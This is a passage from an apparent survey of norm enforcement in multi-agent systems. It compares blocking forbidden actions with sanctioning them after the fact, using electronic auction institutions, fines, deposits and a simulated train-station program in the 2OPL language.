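A designer could add "except in a medical emergency" to the speed limit, and the taxi would no longer be violating it. For the cases a designer foresees, this seems better than letting the taxi break the rule and relying on leniency, but it has three limits.

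Slavkovik and colleagues argue that rules can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. Chess is such an environment, unlike roads and hospitals, which is another reason it illustrates this part of the argument poorly.

Timing is a problem even for exceptions the designer foresaw. A barrier has to determine whether an exception applies before it lets the action through. A speed limiter in the taxi would have to establish that the passenger is ill while the car is still at the kerb, probably on the passenger's word alone. The traffic authority can ask the hospital the next day. Enforcement therefore allows exceptions that would be too easy to abuse if a barrier had to grant them on the spot.

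Protest is the third limit. In another example from Slavkovik and colleagues, activists want a social media platform to permit pictures of breastfeeding and videos about self-examination for cancer, so they post images of breasts that the platform bans as explicit. They post openly and accept being banned. The platform cannot write an exception for these images without conceding the activists' demand. If its software blocked the images as they were posted, other users would see neither the images nor the punishment.

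If the violation remains possible, the institution must still decide how to respond to it. Under the flawless referee, the taxi could speed to the hospital but would be sanctioned every time. A fine equal to the harm done would not reliably separate good violations from bad ones, because a rich owner may be willing to pay as much for a whim as a poor passenger would in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues include a car owner who always speeds because he wants to show that he can afford the fines.

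The proposed scheme treats these cases differently, according to the reasons the agent gives. The institution records every breach and sanctions ordinary violations. If an exception is justified, it waives the sanction but leaves the rule as it is. It sanctions a protester but logs the protest as a sign that the rule may need reform. It also sanctions the show-off, but gives him no say in the reform. The scheme is a conceptual analysis, and nobody has yet tested it on real agents. Because a dishonest agent can make up reasons, the institution has to check them against the evidence.

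When agents keep violating a norm in the same useful way, a system can also change the norm. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a framework for monitoring behaviour, comparing it with the system's objectives and deciding whether to revise the norms. Violations that occur before the revision still need some response.

### Sanctions for programs

Leaving violations possible makes sense only if sanctions affect the agents, and Grossi and colleagues are less confident that they do than their talk of perfect deterrents suggests. They describe two kinds of sanction that suit software agents. The institution can limit what the agent can do next, through a ban or a fine, or act in the agent's place, for example by paying its bills from a deposit the agent left on entry. A sanction may also compensate the victim, which a fine paid to the institution does not.

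The effect of a sanction depends on how the agent works. A simple reactive program has no concept of a sanction, so a ban mainly gives its developer a reason to redesign it. A program that can choose among goals may switch to another goal and lose little. The most sophisticated agents in the classification understand norms, and one that breaks a rule has probably already decided that doing so is worth the penalty.

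Some punishments that work on people are also pointless when applied to programs. Castelfranchi thinks punishment among people serves mainly to convey disapproval, and a person on probation may well take it as a warning. Grossi and colleagues expect that most programs would not respond to probation in this way. They add that milder sanctions would be enough if most agents were built to want to comply, but the operator of an open system cannot count on this.

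### Enforcers that the designer did not program

For electronic institutions, Grossi and colleagues conclude that one level of enforcement is enough, because the designer programs the referee and can assume that it acts as the institution requires. They contrast this with the police, who have private goals and beliefs that no institution can inspect. On this view, the chess match with a fallible referee and a committee is unrealistic for software, and the designer only has to choose between blocking illegal moves and having a flawless referee punish them.

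The assumption is doubtful even for enforcers that the designer programs, because programs contain mistakes. A referee whose programmer forgot the *en passant* rule, which allows a special pawn capture, would punish players every time they made this legal move. A second level of enforcement would help if it gave the players somebody to appeal to, but threatening the referee with a fine would not.

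The authors say in a footnote that the assumption depends on the current state of the art, and that institutions might one day hire outside agents as enforcers. In a related arrangement, which Yan and colleagues list among the traditional approaches to enforcement, some of the agents police the others. Its main drawback, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, is that the programmers of those agents have to implement the monitoring.

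A hired referee may be lazy or corrupt, so the deterrence condition applies to the referee too. Suppose that checking a game costs the referee 5 and the committee re-examines one game in ten. The penalty for skipping a check must be at least 50. If a player offers the referee 20 to look away, the referee gains 25 by skipping the check, so the penalty must be at least 250. Paying agents to monitor one another does not fully solve this problem, since *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* proves for its own scheme that enforcement cannot be perfect when violators act strategically.

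The operator can still end the series of enforcers for illegal moves. The game record shows whether each move was legal, so an ordinary program can do the committee's work and catch any referee who let an illegal move pass. Such a program cannot determine whether a player took advice, because the record shows only that the moves were good.

Slavkovik and colleagues point to recent work by He and others on using language models to detect norm violations. A learned referee of this kind raises a different problem, because its designer trains it instead of writing out its decisions, and so cannot assume that it will apply the rules correctly in a position unlike those in its training data. Once its training is over, a fine will not change its behaviour. The second level has to measure its errors, reverse its wrong decisions, and retrain or replace it.

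An operator has little reason to use a learned referee to decide whether chess moves are legal, because a conventional program can do that. A learned referee is attractive where a norm needs interpretation, such as deciding what counts as "personal data", a problem that Grossi and colleagues deliberately leave aside. But no simple program can check the referee's answer in such cases, so the next level of checking will need either people or another fallible model. Even in 2026, Slavkovik and colleagues provisionally assume that the institution is infallible and leave the right to contest its decisions to future work.

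## Adding violation detection and fines to an electronic institution

AMELI, the Barcelona group's software for running electronic institutions, could block a forbidden bid but could do nothing when a buyer won a box of fish and never paid. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, attribute this to the language designers used to write AMELI's rules. A rule could create an obligation but could not specify a deadline or a sanction.

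Aldewereld and colleagues designed an extension to fill these gaps. With it, the institution detects violations from recorded messages and reacts afterwards. Their paper gives definitions and small examples but no experiment.

### Two kinds of constraint

The extension divides the work between AMELI's infrastructure and a group of enforcer agents that belong to the institution. The infrastructure checks integrity constraints, which describe situations that should not occur. They have the form

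(uttered₁ ∧ … ∧ utteredₙ ∧ e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₘ) ⇒ ⊥

Each *uttered* term means that someone sent a given message in a given scene while that scene was in a given state. The *e* terms are comparisons, such as a price exceeding a limit. If all these terms hold, the infrastructure records a violation, written ⊥.

The enforcer agents hold the dialogical constraints. These have the same kind of left-hand side, but their right-hand side lists messages that must follow. For instance, if a buyer sends a forbidden message, an enforcer must later send the message that fines the buyer.

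The messages in either kind of constraint must match an edge in the scene's graph. A designer who wants to let agents break a norm must therefore draw an edge for the forbidden message and write a constraint against it. AMELI still blocks any message that has no edge, so the designer can choose for each message whether to block it or punish agents for sending it.

### A smoker loses 50 credits

In the paper's first example, smoking is illegal and costs the smoker 50 credits. In AMELI, "smoking" means sending the message *smoke* to everyone in the scene. In simplified notation, the dialogical constraint is

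smoke(A, T) ⇒ deduct(enforcer, A, 50, T′) ∧ T′ > T

If agent *A* smokes at time *T*, an enforcer must deduct 50 from its credit at some later time *T′*.

The institution keeps a state, Δ, which contains the messages sent so far and the conditions that hold. It alternates between two rounds. In one it adds the agents' new messages to the state, and in the other it applies the constraints. Suppose an agent called rex has 200 credits and smokes at time 10, and an enforcer reacts at time 12. The state then develops as follows:

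Δ₀ = { }

Δ₁ = {smoke(rex, 10)}

Δ₂ = {smoke(rex, 10), ⊥, duty to deduct 50 from rex}

Δ₃ = {smoke(rex, 10), ⊥, duty to deduct 50 from rex, deduct(enforcer, rex, 50, 12)}

The first message round adds rex's message. In the processing round, the institution looks for values that make the left-hand side of a constraint match the state, and finds *A* = rex and *T* = 10. The integrity constraint against smoking adds ⊥, and the dialogical constraint adds the enforcer's duty. In the next message round, the enforcer makes the deduction, leaving rex with 150 credits. If rex had sent a harmless message, neither constraint would have matched and the processing round would have added nothing.

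The mark ⊥ does not identify the violator or the norm, so the enforcer finds the violator by matching the original message again. Because Δ is a set, a second smoker does not add a second ⊥. To count violations, an operator would need a mark that includes the violator's name.

The enforcer's duty also has a loophole. The condition *T′* > *T* requires the deduction to come after the smoking but sets no limit on how long after, so an enforcer can put it off forever without breaking the rule. Aldewereld and colleagues point out that a designer can write a further integrity constraint for enforcers that fail to punish, but that constraint would need a time limit to be useful. The rule also doesn't specify which enforcer has to act, so if three were on duty and each deducted the fine, rex would lose 150 credits.

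### When an unpaid bill becomes a violation

The second example is the norm that AMELI could not enforce, that a buyer who has won an item must pay the seller. Two messages matter here, the auctioneer's announcement in the auction scene that *A* has won and *A*'s payment in the payment scene. Aldewereld and colleagues provide a table for translating norms into integrity constraints. It turns "obliged to send this message if *C*" into "*C* holds and nobody has sent the message", which gives

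won(A, item, price) ∧ ¬pay(A, item, price) ⇒ ⊥

Taken literally, this makes every winner a violator as soon as the auctioneer announces the sale, since nobody can pay in the same instant. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues say that theories of obligation often demand instant fulfilment, which they consider impractical because an agent needs time to notice a duty and act on it.

If the norm instead means that the buyer must pay eventually, the institution can never detect a violation, because however long the seller has waited, the buyer could still pay later. Aldewereld and colleagues make the same point about obligations that have only an earliest time, such as "pay after noon". They suggest adding a latest time, which would usually be when the institution closes.

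Suppose the auction house gives winners ten minutes, or 600 seconds. If *T′* is the time of the announcement, the constraint becomes

won(A, item, price, T′) ∧ now ≥ T′ + 600 ∧ ¬∃T [pay(A, item, price, T) ∧ T < T′ + 600] ⇒ ⊥

A buyer who wins at 12:00 and still hasn't paid at 12:05 has not yet committed a violation, because the second condition is still false. If the buyer pays at 12:08, the third condition becomes false and stays false. If the record still contains no payment when 12:10 arrives, all the conditions hold and the infrastructure adds ⊥. A payment at 12:11 may still satisfy the seller, but it comes too late to prevent the violation.

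The published table omits the condition on the current time. Its entry for deadlines requires only that there is no payment before the deadline. That is already true at 12:05, so the institution must wait for the deadline before it applies the constraint. Checking many deadlines every second would take a lot of computation, so Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose a clock in the agent platform that sends a signal when a deadline passes.

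Prohibitions are simpler, because the forbidden message is itself the evidence.

### The norm frame

A constraint is only part of what an institution needs in order to enforce a norm. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose to describe each norm in five fields, and Aldewereld and colleagues take over this norm frame. The original example comes from the rules for allocating organs to transplant patients:

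| Field | What it contains | Organ allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm condition | The norm and when it applies | The allocator must not assign an organ to a recipient before ensuring that the two are compatible |
| Violation condition | A formula for the forbidden state | The allocator has assigned the organ without ensuring compatibility |
| Detection mechanism | The actions that reveal a violation | Raise an alarm when an assignment starts, then look for the compatibility check |
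| Sanction | The actions that punish the violator | Report the allocator to the board |
| Repairs | The actions that restore the system | Stop the assignment, log the incident, wait for the compatibility check, then resume |

The separate field for repairs matters because punishing the allocator does not help a patient who is about to receive the wrong organ. The detection mechanism reacts when the assignment starts, although the violation condition refers to an assignment already made. If the alarm works, the repair interrupts the assignment before it can do harm. This is close to blocking the action, except that the board also learns about the attempt.

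The violation condition and the detection mechanism are separate fields because a condition can be clear but hard to check. A platform can look up a user's access rights at any moment. To find out whether a buyer placed at least one bid before leaving, it would have to search the logs of every round, unless it keeps a yes-or-no entry for each buyer. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest leaving more demanding checks until the system is idle, running them every night, or applying them to a random sample. Some checks have to be done by people with other sources because the software cannot verify the information itself, such as whether the data in a police register are correct.

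### From legal terms to messages

Even a complete frame is useless to AMELI until somebody has connected its terms with actual messages. An auction house may require participants to identify themselves when they enter, but no message in the system is called "identify". Aldewereld and colleagues bridge the gap with a *counts-as* rule:

the participant gives the manager a certificate ∧ the manager checks it *counts as* the participant identifying itself

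Another auction house could use the same norm with a different rule, such as one that accepts a password. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) also bases norms on an institution's interpretation of the concrete world where its agents act.

Identification is easy to check, but other norms are harder. In an example from Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, Dutch police officers should not hold more sensitive information than an investigation needs. No single message shows when an officer has too much, and any rule a programmer could check, such as a maximum number of files, would sometimes be wrong. An officer with few files could still violate the norm, and one with a complicated case could exceed the limit for good reasons. The constraint would then detect violations of the programmer's rule, which only approximates the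 legal one.

Exceptions complicate the translation further. One article of the Dutch rules on police registers requires the system to log automated data retrievals. A later paragraph exempts retrievals that result from linking registers, if somebody has drawn up a report of the link. A program that applied both provisions could conclude both that it must log a retrieval and that it need not. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues want designers to resolve these conflicts before the system runs, because reasoning about exceptions at run time is too slow. The designer can write the exception into the original norm, but the program no longer corresponds to the law article by article and is harder to update when the law changes. For laws that change often, they propose keeping the articles separate and letting a program merge them after each amendment, though that program was still unfinished when they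 wrote.

Norms can also conflict across activities. *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems* (García-Camino, 2010), a doctoral thesis by one of the extension's designers, describes a wire factory that buys copper by auction. A supplier's bid can create a duty to deliver in another activity, which may run on another computer. If one norm permits all suppliers to bid and another bars a supplier that missed earlier deliveries, the institution must determine which norm prevails before accepting or punishing that supplier's bid. García-Camino argues that the system itself should resolve such conflicts, and proposes a distributed version of AMELI that does so.

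### What the violator must do and what others may do

Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti developed a different design for open systems in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*. They too expect some violations, and an agent may have a good reason for one. For example, an auctioneer might break a rule of the auction house because it conflicts with a particular country's trade rules. Sanctions cannot rule out violations, but they can make the system predictable enough for other agents to find it worth using.

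In their model, the designer writes norms for roles, such as auctioneer, because the participants are not yet known. When certain events activate a norm while the system is running, the system creates a commitment for each agent in the role. The commitment records what the agent must do, by when, and to whom it is obligated. Their example is a Dutch auction.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the auctioneer calls 4,000 pesetas at 12:00:00. If five seconds pass without a bid, the auctioneer has two seconds to call a price 10 pesetas lower.

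- At 12:00:05 the norm becomes active, and the system creates a *pending* commitment to call 3,990.
- If the auctioneer calls 3,990 in time, the commitment becomes *fulfilled*.
- If 12:00:07 passes without the call, it becomes *violated*. The auctioneer now has 60 seconds to pay a fine.
- If the auctioneer pays, the commitment becomes *extinguished*. If 12:01:07 passes without payment, it becomes *irrecoverable*.

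The agent owed the action, here the auction house, can also cancel the commitment. Each activation creates a new commitment, so an auctioneer that misses three calls has three separate violations on record, which the single mark ⊥ cannot show.

Fornara and Colombetti call the fine an active sanction, an action that the violator must perform to make up for the violation. A passive sanction is an action that others may take in response. Under the passive sanctions in the example, the system may call the next price itself so that the auction can continue, and it may lower the auctioneer's public reputation. Designers must treat the two kinds differently, because the institution has to check whether the violator has paid a fine, but for a passive sanction it only has to authorize somebody to act.

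Passive sanctions, such as a lowered reputation, do not affect the state of the commitment. An auctioneer that has paid its fine has settled the matter even if the enforcers never lower its reputation, because it is not responsible for their failure to act.

An enforcer that only has the authority to punish can let a violator off, whereas one under a dialogical constraint must punish. Where agents need to know that punishment is certain, Fornara and Colombetti assign the task of punishing to the system itself, which they treat as a special agent that can only follow its specification.

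The model does not specify what happens after a commitment becomes irrecoverable. A designer could add a norm that this event activates, but if its sanction is another fine, the agent may ignore that one too.

### Sanctions besides fines

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016), Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues draw on law, sociology and psychology for a wider range of reactions. Their setting is a local electricity market where households with solar panels sell spare power through a broker. The broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if a seller supplies at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and $0.02 otherwise.

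Three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, agree to supply 350 kilowatt-hours each, which qualifies them for the higher price. Mary neglects to have her panel serviced and it breaks down. If she supplies nothing, the other two sell 700 kilowatt-hours at the lower price, and each receives $7 instead of $17.50.

They can ask her to make up the difference, but they can also suggest regular servicing, trust her less, or warn others about her. Nardin and colleagues classify such reactions along six dimensions:

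| Sanction | Purpose | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Polarity | Discernability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator fines an energy provider | Punishment | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
| The regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days | Incapacitation | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
| The neighbours advise Mary to service her panel | Guidance | Informal | Other-directed | Direct | Positive | Noticeable |
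| The neighbours trust Mary less | Punishment | Informal | Self-directed | Indirect | Negative | Unnoticeable |
| The neighbours tell others that Mary is unreliable | Punishment | Informal | Other-directed | Indirect | Negative | Unnoticeable |

A sanction's issuer is formal if it is a recognised authority. A sanction is self-directed if the agent that applies it also receives it, as when John lowers his own trust in Mary. It is indirect if it affects its target only through what other agents do later. Sanctions can also be used to reward an agent or to enable it to comply, for example by letting a reliable broker trade around the clock.

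The smoker's fine is classified the same way as the fine in the first row. A suspension, in the second row, makes violations impossible for a limited time, whereas regimentation does so permanently. AMELI's governors could impose a suspension simply by refusing a violator's messages for 30 days.

Unnoticeable sanctions can fail to deter violations. If Mary's neighbours quietly stop dealing with her, she may never connect this with the broken panel, though they still protect themselves from another loss and avoid retaliation. Nardin and colleagues also report a comparison by Andrighetto and Villatoro, in which punishment promoted compliance better when punishers told violators which norm mattered as well as penalizing them.

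Nardin and colleagues criticise earlier designs for tying each violation to a fixed sanction. If Mary violates a norm, someone who knows her to be conscientious might do nothing, while someone who has never dealt with her might warn others. Nardin and colleagues therefore separate detecting a violation, deciding on a response and carrying it out. They also add tasks for recording how well a sanction worked and revising the rules. In the extension to AMELI, the designer decides the response in advance, so an enforcer cannot spare a first offender unless the constraint includes that exception. This makes the enforcer more predictable and harder to persuade into leniency. Nardin and colleagues illustrate their scheme with the electricity market but leave experiments to later work.

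### Agents that leave, come back or have nothing to lose

An agent that breaks the payment norm can escape a fine. Aldewereld and colleagues explain that a winner may fail to pay because it lacks the money, no longer wants the item, or has disconnected. The institution can easily detect the missing payment, but it can hardly fine an agent that has disconnected. An active sanction in Fornara and Colombetti's model has the same weakness, since it depends on the violator to act.

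Aldewereld and colleagues propose that every agent pay a security fee on entering and get it back on leaving if it has committed no violation. If a winning buyer defaults, the house uses the fee to pay for the item, which punishes the buyer and compensates the seller.

In the paper, this is another obligation, to pay the fee once the agent has entered. An agent could ignore this obligation too if nothing enforced it. But AMELI controls the way from the entrance to the auction room, so it can enforce payment by blocking each agent at the entrance until it pays. The auction house must also keep the fee until all the agent's deadlines have passed, because a buyer who wins at 12:00 and asks to leave at 12:05 has not yet violated any norm.

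Setting the size of the deposit is difficult. Suppose a buyer wins a box at 4,000 pesetas and then finds the same fish elsewhere for 2,500. Defaulting saves the buyer 1,500, so a buyer who loses a deposit of 1,000 is still 500 better off. If the house can resell the box for only 2,500, the seller is still 500 short after receiving the deposit. A deposit equal to the full price would always be enough, but the buyer would in effect be paying in advance, as in the Fishmarket. Deposits of 4,000 from twenty buyers would tie up 80,000 pesetas even if every buyer were honest, and an agent with little capital could not enter at all.

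Fornara and Colombetti list sanctions that require no payment, including a lower reputation, the loss of certain powers and, as a last resort, expulsion. These depend on recognising the agent when it returns. Aldewereld and colleagues do not discuss agents that come back under a new name, but an extension of the deterrence condition shows what such an agent can avoid:

p × (B + min(V, N)) ≥ G

As before, *p* is the probability of detection and *G* is the gain from the violation. *B* is the deposit that the agent forfeits, *V* is the profit it expects from future trade in the institution, and *N* is the cost of returning under a new name. An expelled agent loses *V* if it stays away or *N* if it returns, and it will choose the smaller loss.

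In the fish buyer example, *G* is 1,500 and detection is certain. Suppose the deposit is 1,000 and the buyer expects to earn 20,000 from later auctions. If a new name costs 100, the buyer loses only 1,100 by defaulting, because it can rejoin under the new name and keep its future trade. If a new name costs 600, the loss is 1,600 and the buyer does better to pay. The certificate that participants show on entry could raise *N* if the issuer gives each owner only one. A buyer who intends to leave the market for good has a *V* of zero, so the deposit alone has to deter it.

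An agent that can't pay the full fine poses a similar problem. If a smoker has only 30 credits left, the dialogical constraint still requires the enforcer to deduct 50, and the paper doesn't explain whether the balance can fall below zero. If it can't, the agent loses 30 credits and can then keep smoking without losing any more, unless the institution suspends or expels it.

Exclusion is also impractical if the other agents need the violator. In the electricity market, a broker whose supplier has failed would like to switch, but no other company in the region can provide enough power. The broker can complain to the regulator, which may fine the supplier. Nardin and colleagues warn that legal proceedings can take so long that an injured party may not pursue even a strong case.

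## A train station program that blocks one offence and fines another

The extended version of AMELI uses separate constructions to block a message and to punish its sender. Researchers at Utrecht designed a programming language, later called 2OPL, in which the code for blocking and the code for punishing look almost the same. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, illustrate it with a simulated railway station, where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform or board a train.

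### Brute facts and institutional facts

The language uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, which hold regardless of any institution, and institutional facts, which hold only because an institution's rules make them so. It is a brute fact that somebody is on a train without a ticket, and an institutional fact that this person has committed an offence. Counts-as rules, which the extension of AMELI also uses, derive institutional facts from brute facts. *Governing Governance* gives Searle's general form as "A counts-as B in a context C". In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager.

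In the station program, the brute facts describe the agents' environment, and the institutional facts record violations. The programmer decides which facts go in which category. Strictly speaking, a ticket is already institutional, since it is a piece of paper that counts as permission to travel. But the program treats whether a passenger has a ticket as a brute fact, so it cannot detect a forged one.

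### The rules

The program that Dastani and colleagues print creates one passenger, whose own code is in a separate file. It keeps track of three brute facts about the passenger, called at_platform, in_train and ticket, all of them false at the start. Three actions can change them:

| Action | When the passenger can do it | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| enter | When not on the platform | The passenger is on the platform |
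| buy_ticket | When without a ticket | The passenger has a ticket |
| embark | When on the platform and not yet in the train | The passenger is in the train and no longer on the platform |

The program also has three rules, in which a minus sign means "not":

| Kind of rule | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Counts-as | {at_platform, −ticket} ⇒ {viol1} | Waiting on the platform without a ticket is an ordinary violation |
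| Counts-as | {in_train, −ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥} | Riding without a ticket is a violation that the system must never allow |
| Sanction | {viol1} ⇒ {fined10} | The ordinary violation leads to a fine |

The sanction rule works in the opposite direction from the counts-as rules. It turns an institutional fact into a new brute fact, a fine of 10 euros.

The interpreter, the software that runs the program, blocks any action that would lead to a state containing the reserved symbol viol⊥. Dastani and colleagues compare such a rule to a gate. To fine passengers on the train instead, a programmer would replace viol⊥ with an ordinary symbol such as viol2 and add a sanction rule for it. Replacing viol1 with viol⊥ would move the gate to the platform entrance. The paper treats the boarding offence both ways, since its introduction describes a station that punishes it with a higher fine. In terms of the Implement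 formula from the chess example, the regimented norms are those whose rules end in viol⊥.

### Two passengers without tickets

The printed rules are written for a single passenger. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) adds a variable to each fact, so that at_platform(X) can be true of one passenger and false of another. The program can then handle two agents, ada and ben, who both start outside the station without a ticket.

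Whenever an agent attempts an action, the interpreter

1. checks that the condition for the action holds,
2. works out what the brute facts would be afterwards,
3. applies the counts-as rules to those facts,
4. refuses the action if the result contains viol⊥, and
5. otherwise applies the sanction rules and moves to the new state.

The table lists only the facts that are true after each attempt.

| Attempt | Brute facts | Institutional facts |
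|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | none |
| ada enters | at_platform(ada), fined10(ada) | viol1(ada) |
| ben enters | at_platform(ada), fined10(ada), at_platform(ben), fined10(ben) | viol1(ada), viol1(ben) |
| ben tries to board | no change | no change |
| ben buys a ticket | at_platform(ada), fined10(ada), at_platform(ben), fined10(ben), ticket(ben) | viol1(ada) |
| ben boards | at_platform(ada), fined10(ada), in_train(ben), fined10(ben), ticket(ben) | viol1(ada) |

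At ben's first attempt to board, the interpreter finds at step 3 that in_train(ben) without ticket(ben) gives viol⊥, so ben stays on the platform.

The interpreter recomputes the institutional facts after every action, so ben's violation disappears once ben has a ticket. The fine remains because it is a brute fact and no rule removes it. The state either contains a fine or doesn't, so ada pays 10 euros once, however long ada stays on the platform. To charge for each offence, a programmer would have to number the fines.

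### What a designer can prove

Because the language defines every step exactly, a designer can prove properties of a program before running it. Dastani and colleagues use a variant of propositional dynamic logic, in which [a]φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of *a*, and ⟨a⟩φ that it is true after at least one. They state three properties of a passenger who starts outside the station without a ticket:

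- [enter] (viol1 ∧ fined10). Entering leads to a violation and a fine.
- ⟨if −ticket then buy_ticket; enter⟩ (at_platform ∧ −fined10). A passenger who buys a ticket first can reach the platform without a fine.
- [enter; embark] ⊥. Here ⊥ is a statement that is never true, so the formula means that the passenger cannot complete this sequence at all.

The proof of the third property starts from the fact that entering does not change whether the passenger has a ticket. A passenger who enters without one therefore reaches the platform without one. Boarding would then lead to a state with in_train and −ticket, which the second counts-as rule marks with viol⊥. An axiom of the logic rules out such states.

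Under another printed axiom, an agent can perform any action whose condition holds, and the condition for boarding does not mention a ticket. Taken literally, this axiom contradicts the gate, and together with the other axioms it makes even the starting state impossible. It is therefore safer to base the guarantee on the interpreter. If the initial state does not contain viol⊥ and the interpreter never moves to a state that does, the system can never reach such a state, as the paper also points out.

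Aştefănoaei and colleagues checked the example with Maude, a tool that can run a language definition and search the states a program can reach. Their passenger planned to enter and board without buying a ticket. The search showed that a fine always followed. With the gate rule switched off, they found a run in which the passenger travelled without a ticket. With the rule switched on, this was impossible, but the passenger got stuck because its plan contained no other action.

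These results depend on strong assumptions. The system must observe every action agents take in the environment, and the program must determine what each action does. Dastani and colleagues also limit the approach to closed systems, in which the programmer lists the agents in advance but need not know how they work inside. A simulation can meet all these conditions. A real station may not, because a passenger could board through a window while the program's state still places them outside the train.

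A proof also covers only the stated properties. As printed, *enter* requires only that the passenger is not on the platform, so ben could enter again after boarding and be on the platform and in the train at the same time. None of the three properties excludes this.

### Fines that come late

The interpreter checks for viol⊥ before it completes an action, but it applies the rules that impose a fine afterwards. Aştefănoaei and colleagues show that whether a fine is guaranteed therefore depends on when the system applies those rules.

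Suppose a driver runs a red light and the system withdraws the fine from the driver's bank account. This may overdraw the account, which is a further violation with its own fee. If the system applies the counts-as rules and the sanction rules only once after each action, it doesn't check whether the fine itself caused a violation. It could instead reapply both sets of rules until they produce nothing new, but with badly written rules this may never end.

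Sanctions can also run as a separate process, like the fines that follow a speed camera's recordings. The designer then has to assume fairness, which means that the system eventually applies any rule that remains applicable. Fairness sets no deadline, so the fine may come very late. If detection also runs separately, a shopper in a supermarket without cameras can take a product without paying and return it before the system applies any rule. The gate works in all these versions because the check for viol⊥ remains part of the action.

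### Whether the fine changes anybody's behaviour

Whether passengers buy tickets depends on what they want, so proving that a fine follows every violation does not prove that they will. *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) proposes analysing such a program as a game. Each agent prefers some runs of the system to others, and the designer specifies which runs are desirable. The norms and sanctions succeed if rational agents keep to the desirable runs in an equilibrium, for example a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

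Their short paper contains no worked example, but a crowded station shows why the equilibrium matters. Suppose 100 passengers can either queue for a ticket outside or enter at once, pay a 10-euro fine and buy a ticket on the platform without waiting. Each person who queues raises the cost of waiting by 12 cents for everyone in the queue. If all 100 queue, waiting costs each of them 12 euros, so any one of them would do better to pay the fine. In equilibrium, 83 passengers queue at a cost of 9.96 euros each and 17 pay the fine. The program detects and fines all 17, as the designer proved it would, but they still violate the norm. A fine of 13 euros would make everybody queue.

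A designer with many agents would want a computer to check this. *Norm Based Mechanism Design*, which develops the approach further, places the problem at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Computer scientists generally believe that problems at these levels are harder than NP-complete problems.

The analysis also assumes that agents take the fine into account, whereas the gate works regardless of what agents know or want. Dastani and colleagues do not require agents to reason about norms, and an agent that cannot do so may keep incurring fines. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, therefore links 2OPL to a language for agents that can reason about norms. A shared store holds the state of the environment and the norms and sanctions currently in force.

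### Choosing for each norm

Switching between blocking and fining takes little code, so a designer can choose separately for each norm. Dastani and colleagues favour fines where agents should keep their autonomy, and the example in their introduction omits individual ticket checks to avoid queues. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer point out in *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* that blocking requires the system to know what an action will do, as an operating system does when it disables operations for users without permission. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, who work on a different normative language, reserve blocking for norms whose violation would put the organisation at serious risk. None of them gives a procedure for choosing between the two.

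The choice between blocking an offence and fining it can depend partly on whether the harm can be undone. A fine can make up for an unpaid fare, but not for an injury to a passenger who walks onto the track. Tinnemeier and colleagues also describe conference management software that lets authors register after the deadline, possibly for a higher fee, but blocks late registration by anybody else. It also prevents a reviewer from being an author. Tinnemeier and colleagues don't explain these choices, but the difference in harm could justify them. The higher fee can pay for the extra work that a late registration causes, but it can't remove what a reviewer has learned from a competitor's paper.

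Checking beforehand also takes time. In the simulation, the interpreter looks up one fact, but at a real gate, if each check takes two seconds, 600 passengers need 20 minutes to get through. Inspectors on the train can check a sample of passengers instead, but then offenders are no longer certain to be fined, as they are in the program.

Some norms can be checked only late in an activity. In another of Tinnemeier and colleagues' examples, passengers may buy their tickets during the journey, so a violation occurs only when somebody gets off without one. If the programmer put viol⊥ in this rule, the interpreter would refuse to let passengers off until they had paid, like the exit barriers in some underground systems. But it would also prevent passengers without tickets from leaving the train during a fire.

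The programmer could add −emergency to the conditions of that rule, but, as with the taxi's speed limiter, the system would then have to know about the emergency before it lets anybody act. An exception to the platform fine would take two rules in the 2008 language, because a sanction rule there can refer only to institutional facts:

{−emergency} ⇒ {unexcused}

{viol1, unexcused} ⇒ {fined10}

In an emergency, the program then records the violation as an institutional fact but imposes no fine. In Yan and colleagues' language, a sanction rule can test for the emergency directly.

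A fine also does less damage when the norm is mistaken. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* describes a road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour. The designer wants every car to leave the road within 35 minutes, but the journey takes 40 minutes at the limit. With a fine, a driver can still break the limit and meet the designer's aim, and lowering the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 euros encourages more drivers to do so. If the system blocked speeding, no car could leave in time until somebody changed the rule.

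Designers can also combine the two treatments. Tinnemeier and colleagues let a passenger travel without a ticket once, for a fine of 50, and block any second attempt. Their rule is

F (viol(i) ∧ XF (in_train(i) ∧ −ticket(i))) ⇒ viol⊥

where viol(i) stands for passenger *i*'s first offence on a train, F means "at some moment" and X "at the next moment". The rule applies if the passenger offended once and is on a train without a ticket at any later moment.

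Read literally, the rule also covers later moments of the same journey. Suppose ben boards without a ticket for the first time, and ada then tries to enter the platform. Ben would still be on the train without a ticket after her action, so the rule gives viol⊥ and the interpreter blocks the action. Nobody else can do anything until ben buys a ticket or gets off. To express the intended meaning, the rule must also require that ben left the train between the two offences.

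## A trading institution that changes its fines when violations rise

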